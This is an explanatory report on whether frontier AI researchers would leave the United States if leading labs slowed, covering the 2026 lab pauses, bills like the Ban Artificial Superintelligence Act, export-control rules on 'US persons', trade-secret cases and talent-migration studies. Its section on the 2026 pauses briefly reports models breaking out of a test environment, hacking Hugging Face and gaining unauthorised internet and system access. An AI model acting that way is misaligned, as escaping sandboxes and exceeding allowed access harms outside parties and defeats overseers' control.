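# Where frontier AI researchers would go if leading US labs slowed

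## What would a US slowdown stop, and who might leave?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few US-owned companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train most of them. Frontier researchers, the scientists and engineers whose work directly improves these models, are a small group, and many of them came to the United States from abroad. During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused or delayed some training over safety worries, and their chief executives began to argue for slowing the whole industry. A slowdown here means deliberately reducing the pace of frontier training or research, whether one company chooses to, several agree to, or a law requires it. Nobody has yet tried a large and lasting slowdown in the United States, and a common objection is that the researchers would carry on somewhere else.

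### The two claims

The objection predates the pauses. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that one of the harms of a pause would be to push research on more capable models underground and into countries with looser rules.

More recent versions of the relocation argument tend to be about companies or countries. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligent AI outright, uses it against half measures in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, arguing that if Congress banned only new data centres, US companies could build them in the United Arab Emirates or China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, according to a Reuters report relayed by Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. That could be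 true even if no researcher changed jobs. Ritesh Malik, an Indian investor, addressed the movement of people more directly when he told NDTV (2026) that friendly rules in India could draw "global builders, compute and talent" as AI became more contested in the United States.

Writers who do focus on researchers leaving mostly blame something other than a slowdown. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a congressional commission on China that Beijing both tempts and coerces AI researchers to move, and that US policies that repel foreign talent have helped it. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race*, warned that the Trump administration could squander the US lead by pushing Chinese researchers out. Wu, in *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars*, puts more weight on China's pull, since several Chinese founders told her they found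 it easier to build a company at home. Together, these make a better case for the objection than its usual proponents do. If some researchers put up with visa trouble and distance from family because the best work is in California, stopping that work removes their reason to do so.

The opposing claim is that most would stay. Its main support is a Carnegie Endowment study (2025) that traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers (people whose first degree is from a university in China) working at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie fellow who followed their careers, credited the United States' "staying power as a magnet for top-tier researchers" in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The result is impressive because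 relations between the two governments worsened throughout those years.

The count is weaker evidence about a slowdown, because US labs were speeding up between 2019 and 2025. It measures how well the United States keeps people while it offers them the most advanced work in the field. Sheehan told the same reporter that China had very few openings at the forefront of AI five or ten years earlier and has lots now.

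ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, answered the objection differently in December 2026. Its article argues that the United States could slow down alone and probably keep its lead, because Chinese labs have far less computing power and make much of their progress by closely following US models. It cites an estimate that the top US labs have roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones. The article is about the gap between models and doesn't estimate how many people would move. But the difference in compute matters to anyone considering a move, since a researcher who left for a Chinese lab would have much less to work with.

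Both claims could be true. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, had about 300 people when it released Kimi K3, a model that Wu describes as ranked alongside the flagships of OpenAI and Anthropic. So even if most US researchers stayed, the minority who left could staff a serious competitor. The United States might also lose specialists who would otherwise have moved there. In *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?*, a report from the consultancy BCG, Lang, Zhukov and colleagues (2025) argue that even a modest fall in the number of AI specialists arriving in the United States could greatly help Britain, Canada, Japan, the EU and some Gulf states.

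### What exactly stops

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an overview of the 2023 debate, sorted pauses by purpose, such as giving the government time to set up a regulator. A researcher wondering whether to leave probably cares less about a pause's purpose than about which work it stops.

Labs first pretrain a model on a very large amount of data, which takes many chips a long time. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding the model when it succeeds at tasks. Other teams work on inference (running finished models), safety testing, security and products.

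Stopping a single training run affects the people preparing it, but they can usually run smaller experiments, fix the training code or get ready for the restart. A halt to all frontier training would take away the usual work of the pretraining and RL teams at the same time, and eventually that of everyone who builds on the next model. Of the slowdowns under discussion, this one would leave the most researchers without their normal work, though safety, security and product staff could carry on.

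Limits on automated AI research restrict a lab's use of its own models to build their successors. Anthropic adopted a mild form in November 2026, a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help create the next one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). A rule like this leaves few people idle. It may even make human researchers more valuable for a while, since they'd have to do some of the model's work themselves.

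Delaying public release stops the least. ChinaTalk does not consider it pacing, because capabilities inside the lab keep growing at the same rate, and the people who train the models keep training them.

Two other proposals fall between these. One is to limit compute, which would cut back every team's experiments instead of halting one team. The other is a common ceiling on capability, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that under his plan, developers would commit not to cross agreed limits until they could monitor their models better. One measure would be perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that gains made after pretraining can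 raise a model's abilities without changing the perplexity measured during pretraining. A ceiling on perplexity alone would therefore mainly restrict pretraining teams, while RL teams could keep working, and Pachocki wants to combine it with other measurements. A pretraining researcher who hit the ceiling would gain nothing by moving to another lab that had signed up to it. Whether the law could still restrict a researcher who moved to a lab that hadn't signed up is a separate question.

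### The pauses of 2026

The real pauses were all partial and mostly short.

In April, Anthropic froze for roughly a month all changes to its production RL environments, the practice tasks its models train on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had been producing environments faster than it could check them. The staff who had built the environments spent the month testing and repairing them, and the company flagged more than 10% as faulty. Starting in early April, Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and rotated some researchers out of pretraining and RL. Each team had to meet set criteria before going back, and most had done so by early summer.

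OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July, when its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then restored the work case by case. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had halted RL training for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Much of the work on Astra, then its unreleased flagship, was also waiting for tighter security. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued.

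Meanwhile, Anthropic found that its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. It paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and suspended its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of the two companies that "neither is stopping". Most of Anthropic's RL was running again by 31 August.

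Probably the broadest halt of the year came in September, when OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*; RL training and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI barred internet access for training before resuming. The company also dropped its plan to release Astra's successor that month, after the model did worse on safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Exame cites.

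On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety work by January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Most important for the workforce, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference to safety projects (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026).

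The labs gave people other work during each stoppage, and everyone could expect to return to their old work within weeks. Many Anthropic employees had even signed a letter asking for coordinated pacing. Researchers had little reason to emigrate, so the 2026 pauses are a poor test of what they would do if frontier training stopped for a year or more.

### The prospect of legal limits

Before November, a binding US limit looked unlikely. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* recounts that Senator Bernie Sanders had demanded in August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause development, and had threatened Senate action if they did not. A bill from Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt new data centres had stalled in committee. The White House and Republican leaders in Congress opposed slowing down.

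The Democrats' sweeping win in the midterm elections changed the odds of a slowdown, though perhaps by less than investors feared when the Nasdaq fell 5.5% in a day. Malik told NDTV that he thought broad new laws were unlikely before 2029 because the White House still opposed them. He expected hearings with the heads of AI labs, closer scrutiny of data centres and a fight over whether the federal government can override state AI laws. Praveen Agrawal, who heads the Indian arm of OakNorth, a business that relies heavily on AI, said that data-centre capacity already under construction should keep model upgrades on track through 2028. If both are right, further voluntary pauses and an agreement among companies are nearer possibilities than broad new laws.

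Amodei's November essay sketches a law that would go further, blocking the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. He still calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable".

### The people

There is no good public count of frontier researchers at the five labs. Anthropic moved more than 100 people out of RL, pretraining and inference and still planned to begin pretraining in January, so those teams must have well over 100 people. Chinese labs' team sizes are another rough guide. Besides Moonshot's 300, Wu cites a Stanford Hoover Institution study that tracked 356 researchers behind the core models of DeepSeek, another leading Chinese lab. If each of the five US labs has at least 300 frontier researchers, there are at least 1,500 in total, and there could easily be several thousand. This is a guess based on team sizes,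 and it would change a good deal depending on how the labs define a researcher.

Slightly more is known about where they come from. The Paulson Institute, a US think tank, found that 38% of top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had first degrees from Chinese universities. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia, whose article KrASIA republished, that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of US AI research. Neither figure is specific to the five labs. The Paulson Institute drew its sample from authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so it includes university staff and leaves out people who have stopped publishing, as many in the labs have. The sample is also four years old.

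A first degree is also a sometimes poor proxy for other facts. Studies that use it don't count someone born in Chengdu with a bachelor's degree from Berkeley as Chinese-origin, but they do count a naturalised American with a first degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Birthplace gives some indication of family and language. Citizenship and permanent residence affect how US export law treats a person, and visa status affects whether someone who loses a job can remain in the country. Studies use the first degree because it appears on a CV. The labs don't publish any of this information, including first degrees, for their research staff.

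Faced with a slowdown, a frontier researcher could do any of these things:

- stay at the lab, on the same work at a slower pace or on something else, such as safety
- join another US employer, including a startup
- transfer to a US lab's office in another country
- join a foreign employer
- found a new company, in the United States or abroad
- leave AI

The objection to a slowdown depends on people ending up at a foreign employer or a new company abroad. A transfer to a US lab's foreign office might support the objection, depending on whether the limits apply there.

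One person can have several of these choices at once. When Yang Zhilin finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019, Apple wanted to hire him, and he could have taken a postdoctoral post at Stanford or MIT. An Apple executive offered him a job in the company's Beijing office so that he could live at home. According to Wu, Yang turned them all down, went back to China and later founded Moonshot.

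## Which kinds of slowdown would still let researchers work elsewhere?

Yang had so many options in 2019 partly because nobody restricted the work at the places that wanted him. In a slowdown, some of those options would disappear, depending on who the limit applies to. It could apply to one company, the labs that sign an accord, every large developer in a country, anyone who uses certain chips, or the researchers themselves.

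### Pauses, accords and laws on developers

A company that pauses on its own binds only its own staff. Moving to one of its foreign offices wouldn't normally let a researcher avoid the pause, since the same managers control training there. But the researcher can resign and do similar work for a rival the next month, without leaving San Francisco.

If the leading labs agreed to slow down together, researchers could not avoid the slowdown by moving to another lab that had signed. They could still join smaller companies outside the agreement or start their own. The agreement would limit only the signatories' own training, so it would not bind researchers who resign.

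A law could cover companies that refuse to sign, though its effect would depend heavily on how it measures size. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, scales its audits to a developer's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A new startup with little revenue would probably face lighter audits. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk".

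The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the most sweeping US proposal of late 2026, instead bases its limit on computation. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar followed in the House a day later. The House version would bar anyone, including small startups, from training, modifying or fine-tuning a system that takes at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

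Researchers could still develop AI systems below the bill's computing limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the limit. But not all work below the limit would be allowed, because the bill separately bans systems with certain dangerous traits, such as the capacity to deceive people or modify their own functions (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

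Individuals would face penalties too. Company decision-makers and people with no company could get up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Employees who don't make the decisions could be banned from the industry for ten years (HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*). Ordinary researchers would therefore mainly risk being shut out of American AI, which might make a foreign job look better.

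The bill would probably not reach an American who joined a French company in Paris, because US courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. To stop superintelligence elsewhere, the bill relies on international agreements, allied coordination and export controls, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A US lab's own Paris office is a harder case, because developers would need a federal charter, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, and a regulator could perhaps make the charter depend on what the company does overseas. A state law would reach less far, although a state can impose duties on any developer that sells to its residents.

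Neither version of the bill has left committee. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, wants a pause to top her party's agenda on the first day of the new Congress. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto it. Casar has said that some in the tech industry object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international deal. But an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer endorsed the bill by name in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

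### Limits that follow the chips

Sanders's earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. ControlAI fairly objects that companies would respond to such bans by building abroad. A stronger limit would apply to advanced chips wherever they are, or to every subsidiary a US company owns.

The government already has the legal means to do this. Under its foreign direct product rules, it claims control over some goods that foreign factories make with American technology, and it widened those rules in October 2022 (Arnold & Porter, 2022). It could impose similar conditions on chips in Abu Dhabi or in a lab's London subsidiary. A researcher who transferred there would then face the same cap on experiments.

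Foreign employers could still hire, and could train on whatever chips lay outside US control, such as Huawei's.

The table shows which ways of working elsewhere each limit would leave open. Remote work means living in the United States while working for a foreign lab. Limits on persons have two rows because their effect depends heavily on whether they cover all frontier work or only work for Chinese employers.

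| Who or what the limit covers | Smaller US company | US lab's foreign office | Foreign employer | Remote work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Open | Closed at that company, open at others | Open | Open |
| Labs in an accord | Open if the company hasn't signed | Closed | Open if the employer hasn't signed | Open if the employer hasn't signed |
| Large developers, by law | Open below the threshold | Unclear; depends on the law's reach abroad | Open | Doubtful, since the work happens in the US |
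| US chips and US-owned subsidiaries | Open for small training runs | Open for small training runs | Open on chips outside US control | Open on chips outside US control |
| US persons working for Chinese employers | Open | Open | Closed in China, open in allied countries | Closed for Chinese labs |
| US persons doing frontier work for anyone | Closed | Closed to US persons | Closed to US persons | Closed |

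### The "US persons" rule

US export law already has a rule of the kind described in the last two rows. Section 744.6 of the export regulations had for years barred US persons from helping with nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons projects, and the government broadened it in March 2021, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. A US person is a citizen or permanent resident anywhere in the world, anyone located in the United States, or a US-organised entity. The prohibited "support" includes "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" a forbidden use, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*.

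In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, extended the rule to Chinese chipmaking. This was the first time the rule had applied to an ordinary commercial industry. Gordon (2022), in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*, overstated the change by describing it as the first time that export controls on China had applied to people, since the older weapons rule already did.

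Congress had told the president to control US persons' activities connected with weapons, foreign maritime nuclear projects and foreign military intelligence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the statute. That list doesn't include chips, so the bureau notified US persons that certain chip activities *could* involve support for weapons and therefore needed a licence. A rule against training AI models for Chinese companies would need a similar argument about AI and weapons, or a new statute.

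US persons now needed a licence to ship, transfer or service chipmaking equipment and materials at Chinese plants that produce advanced chips, or to help others do so. This applied even to items with too little American content for ordinary export controls. The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren’t going to work the same* (2022) gives the thresholds as 16 or 14 nanometres for logic chips, 128 layers for flash memory and 18 nanometres for DRAM, and suggests that the government chose them to freeze China's abilities at that level.

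Two features of the rule's wording as of August 2026 would matter for an AI version. The rule covers people who approve shipments, deliver goods or service machines, but not those who do clerical work. It also exempts from the chip clauses anyone who works for a company headquartered in the United States or a listed friendly country, unless a Chinese entity owns most of that company. An AI rule with the same exemption would still let researchers work at any US lab's foreign office and for most European employers.

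### The Americans who left Chinese chip firms

The rule did not require every American in Chinese chipmaking to resign, though many people stopped work anyway. Within weeks, The China Project corrected the claim that they all had to resign. *China Semiconductor Regulations, Episode II*, by export lawyers Whitten, Maberry and colleagues (2022), advised that US staff could keep their citizenship and still contribute to their Chinese companies in permitted ways.

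Foreign suppliers acted first. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip equipment, told its US-based staff to stop all contact with Chinese customers. Asia Times, citing a Taiwanese report, said American engineers at KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron began leaving Chinese plants within days. These employees were following orders, so their departures are weak evidence of what they would have chosen.

Chinese companies reacted too. Naura, an equipment maker in Beijing, told employees with US nationality to stop research immediately. An analysis by the consultancy IDTechEx, published in Semiconductor Digest, described "mass withdrawals", with resignations at companies including the memory makers YMTC and CXMT. It relied on news reports from the first weeks and gave no headcount. Some of the evidence circulating at the time was even weaker, including chat records that a Twitter user had posted.

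The data on executives are better. The Asia Business Daily's *What about US export controls* found at least 43 American executives at Chinese semiconductor companies, and Evertiq reported a similar estimate across 16 listed firms. Cao's *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle* reported that several had worked in the US industry and become citizens before returning to China. These returnees resemble the Chinese-origin researchers in today's AI labs, but are later in their careers.

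The most detailed case is AMEC, a toolmaker in Shanghai. Its founder, Gerald Yin, who had spent 20 years in Silicon Valley, and six other senior managers and key researchers were US citizens. South China Morning Post reported soon after the rule came out that AMEC had announced its business was running normally. But US directors later resigned from its board (South China Morning Post), and Tom's Hardware reported departures that cut the core technical team from nine to seven (*Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements*).

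Yin stayed on as chief executive and was still a US citizen when those two executives left. According to Zhang (2025), AMEC's 2024 annual report then disclosed that he had given up US citizenship and become a Chinese national again, though the company didn't give a reason.

The rule made people stop working very quickly, well before most of them could have known exactly what it covered. It had much less effect on AMEC, which kept its founder and most of its technical core, and the person the company most needed changed his nationality.

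### Three researchers leave for Beijing

Suppose the government extended the rule to training frontier AI models for Chinese companies, and three Chinese-born colleagues then left a San Francisco lab for the same lab in Beijing. One is a naturalised US citizen, one is a permanent resident with a green card, and one is on an H-1B, a temporary visa that ties skilled workers to an employer.

The citizen breaks the law on the first day of work, because the export regulations apply to US persons "wherever located" (*Activities of U.S. and foreign persons subject to the EAR*, another section of the Code of Federal Regulations). The same is true of the green-card holder for as long as the green card lasts.

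The H-1B holder was also a US person while in San Francisco, because the definition includes anyone located in the United States. Advising the Beijing lab from California would have been illegal. Once in Beijing, the H-1B holder is a foreign national in a foreign country, and the rule no longer applies. The US government can't write an equivalent rule for foreign persons, as Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* points out, but it can get some of the same effect by controlling goods.

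The other two can also free themselves from the rule. The citizen can renounce citizenship, as Yin did, and the green-card holder can surrender permanent residence. Chip executives told Pandaily in 2022 that renouncing would not be easy overnight, and many of those affected had families and assets in the United States. Neither step would excuse work they had already done for the Beijing lab.

A person-based rule therefore works best on people who have settled in America, who are probably also the least likely to leave. It does not apply to recent arrivals once they leave the country. Giving H-1B researchers green cards faster would bring more of them under the rule and also give them a reason to stay.

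No such rule covers AI today. A US citizen may take a job at DeepSeek unless they know that the work may assist weapons or military-intelligence uses. The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act*, a bill Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025, comes fairly close to such a rule. It would ban exporting AI technology or intellectual property to China or transferring it within China (U.S. Senate (2025)). On a broad reading, the ban could cover a researcher of any nationality who explains an American training method to colleagues in Beijing.

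### What leavers may take with them

Researchers who are free to leave still can't take everything with them, because export law covers technical know-how as well as machines. If a lab in California shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa, the law treats this as an export to China. The lab needs a licence for this "deemed export", just as it would to email the file to Beijing. Green-card holders don't count as foreign for this purpose.

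If the US government put frontier training methods on the export control list, labs would have to get licences for their Chinese staff on H-1B visas or keep them away from the most advanced work. That would reduce the know-how those researchers could take elsewhere, and it would also give them a good reason to quit. The controls would still apply to the know-how after they left, but to enforce them the government would have to find out what a researcher had said in, for example, a meeting in Beijing.

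Export controls exempt published work, so anyone may take the contents of a paper to any country. Results of what the regulations call "fundamental research" are generally exempt too. These exemptions matter less than they once did, because labs leave many of their best training methods unpublished.

Trade-secret law covers those unpublished methods. The main AI case so far involves Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer and US permanent resident. He uploaded more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account while secretly dealing with two Chinese companies, one of which he founded, according to trial evidence reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026). In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

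In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage verdicts, ruling that prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). On the remaining counts, the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months, above the standard range of zero to six months, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The State Department has sanctioned his business network, and he is appealing (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

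Ding went to prison for copying files. Resigning from Google to start an AI company in China was legal, and someone who took no files would be much harder to prosecute, even though trade-secret law can cover things a person has memorised. A civil suit is easier to bring but may do little to stop the new company's work. Applied Materials sued AMEC and Yin in 2007 for allegedly stealing trade secrets, and they settled after two and a half years (Caixin Global (2026)). AMEC went on to become one of China's largest equipment makers.

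A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a rival for a set period. California law makes these clauses void for ordinary employees, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't use them on their San Francisco researchers. British courts will enforce one if it is reasonable in length and scope, and Google DeepMind has used them in Britain. In a slowdown, its London researchers might be less free to change jobs than colleagues in California. A clause of several months would outlast either of OpenAI's 2026 training pauses, but in a slowdown of several years it would only delay people's moves.

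### Treaties that would stop the research

All the limits so far leave at least one country where the work can continue. A treaty could stop it in most of those countries, and some draft treaties would restrict researchers as well as machines.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap (2023)* proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. The moratorium would work mainly by capping computing power. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, go further. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Members would also outlaw research that makes general models more capable or violations harder to detect. Specialised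 uses such as self-driving cars could continue.

They argue for restricting research because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third each year. If that continued for four years, the same ability would take 1/81 of the original computation, so a run that began at the prohibited level of 10²⁴ would need only about 1.2 × 10²². A few months later it would fall below the monitoring line, and nobody would have to report it. A single invention can save more computation than a year of this progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

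A researcher who moves to a lab with few chips can still find ways to get more out of them, so a cap on compute would lose its effect faster if many algorithm researchers moved to labs it didn't cover.

To check compliance, the coalition would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check the permitted medium-sized runs for unfamiliar training methods, which would be evidence of forbidden research. A researcher determined to continue would have to find a country outside the agreement, and that country would face chip export controls and possibly sanctions. China already limits some of its AI experts' travel, so it might find its part of the agreement easier to enforce than the United States would.

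Americans would challenge a research ban as a limit on free speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein fought export controls on encryption code, and a federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the controls violated the First Amendment. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court ruled. Scher and colleagues reply that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. That precedent is weaker than it may seem, because the government dropped its best-known attempt to enforce the restrictions, against a 1979 magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, before any higher court had settled whether they were constitutional.

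A ban on working for certain employers is easier to defend in court than a ban on publishing. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law against giving training or expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even though the help consisted of speech. Foreign AI labs are very different from terrorist groups, but a court would probably see paid work for a foreign lab as closer to that case than to publishing a paper. The "US persons" rule mostly avoids the speech problem by exempting published research. MIRI's draft can't easily include that exemption, because one of its purposes is to stop the publication of algorithms.

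The other worry is enforcement, since nobody can inspect what a researcher thinks about at home, and a government that tried would need intrusive powers. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the monitoring of researchers, but they consider the present race a greater risk to freedom because it could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence. They want the checks to be non-invasive. Interviews and whistleblowers would probably expose a team of fifty, but could easily miss two people with a laptop. Those two would still need a large cluster to test their idea at scale, and under the draft any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

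## How many AI researchers have already left the United States?

The US government has not yet placed any of these limits on AI researchers, so those who left in recent years were mostly free to go. Nobody has a complete count. The available figures come from conference papers, recruiters, online career profiles and records of new PhDs, and they seem to conflict. Carnegie's 2025 study found that only 13 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers left the United States in six years. A 2026 study by another Carnegie team found that China had overtaken the United States as the country where the largest number of elite AI researchers work.

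Both can be true because the study of 100 people counts how many moved during a period, while the comparison of countries counts how many were in each place on one date. The number of researchers in China can grow quickly without anyone leaving California if more Chinese graduates start their careers at home.

### One hundred researchers, six years later

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) comes closest to measuring a departure rate. Its 100 researchers came from the Paulson Institute's sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, when the conference accepted about 20% of submissions.

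Thirteen departures in six years is about 2.3% a year, if the rate was constant (when 97.7% stay each year, about 87% remain after six years). Ten of the thirteen went to China, so the rate for China alone is about 1.8% a year.

The sample has only 100 researchers, so the true rate could easily be 50% higher than the estimate. If they are treated as a random sample of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States, the 95% confidence interval for departures over six years is about 8% to 21%, or 1.3% to 3.8% a year. For moves to China alone, the interval is roughly 0.9% to 3.1% a year.

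The constant rate is also only an assumption. Sheehan and Zhuang compared two dates, so they can't show when people left. If all 13 had left in the last two years, the rate in those years would have been nearly 7%. Anyone who left and came back between the two dates counts as having stayed.

Of the 87 who stayed, 40 are professors, 41 work at US companies, and six are finishing doctorates or working as postdocs. More than half of those at companies work for seven large technology firms, including Google and Meta but also Apple and Tesla. So perhaps a few dozen of the original 100 do anything like frontier research today, which is too few for their departure rate to mean much.

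At least five of the ten who went to China became professors there, so at most five joined or founded a Chinese company, or about 0.9% of the group a year. This rate is the most relevant to the fear that researchers would continue frontier work at a rival lab. It is very low but not very reassuring, because one of those few people was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot.

### China overtakes the United States

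In September 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published a much larger count, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China. They traced 10,280 of the 25,677 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025 from first degree to current employer. The career histories came from OpenReview, the site NeurIPS uses for submissions, where researchers enter their own details. According to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, Ma and Yang processed the histories with AI coding tools and had people check the results.

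The table compares the study's results with those for NeurIPS 2022. *The two-horse AI talent race* (Hindustan Times) gives the head counts, and *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* (The Information) gives each country's exact share.

| | NeurIPS 2022 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 9,617 | 25,677 |
| Authors traced | 3,153 | 10,280 |
| Traced authors with a first degree from China | 1,460 | 5,903 |
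| Traced authors with a first degree from the US | 623 | 1,369 |
| Share working in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Share working in the US | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Chinese-origin authors working in China | 57% | 69% |
| US-origin authors working in the US | about 90% | 89% |

The US share of NeurIPS authors fell from 46% to 34% between the 2022 and 2025 counts, but the number working in the United States rose. If the traced authors are typical of the rest, that number roughly doubled, from about 4,500 to about 8,800, while the number in China grew from about 2,600 to about 10,400 and overtook the US total.

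The share of Chinese-origin researchers working outside China fell from 43% to 31%, but their estimated number rose from about 1,900 to 4,600. Chinese-origin researchers' share of the AI researchers working in the United States also rose by four percentage points.

### What the headline figures mean

The last two rows of the table give retention rates, the share of people with a first degree from a country or region who now work there. The rate is 77% for South Korea, 60% for Europe and 10% for India.

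The US rate of 89% doesn't confirm the smaller study's finding that 87 out of 100 stayed, because it covers only people who took their first degrees in the United States, most of whom are presumably American. It leaves out everyone who arrived later for a doctorate or a job, about two-thirds of the US total. China's 69% combines people who never left with people who went abroad and returned, so it doesn't measure how many returned.

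The Carnegie Endowment also reports that the United States "saw a net gain of +2,145 researchers in 2025" and that China had a net loss of 1,729. These figures are the number of researchers working in each country minus the number who took their first degrees there. They cover all moves since graduation, including those of people who arrived in the 1990s, rather than one year's migration. Among the traced authors, 1,369 had US first degrees, and adding 2,145 gives 3,514, which is exactly the number working in the United States (34.2% of the sample). For China, 5,903 graduates minus 1,729 leaves 4,174, or 40.6%.

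The study's most quoted figure is a ratio of 30 to 1 between the United States and China, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. According to the study's note on the 2022 figure, this is the number of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States divided by the number of US-origin researchers in China. The study labels it the "balance of talent flows", which is easy to misread. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), for example, reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States, "only one in China made the opposite journey".

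Suppose there are 300 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States and ten US-origin researchers in China, a ratio of 30 to 1. If 60 of the 300 move back to Beijing, they leave the first group but don't join the second, because their first degrees are Chinese, and the ratio falls to 24 to 1. If 60 new doctoral students arrive from China in the same year, the ratio returns to 30 to 1 and doesn't reflect the 60 returns.

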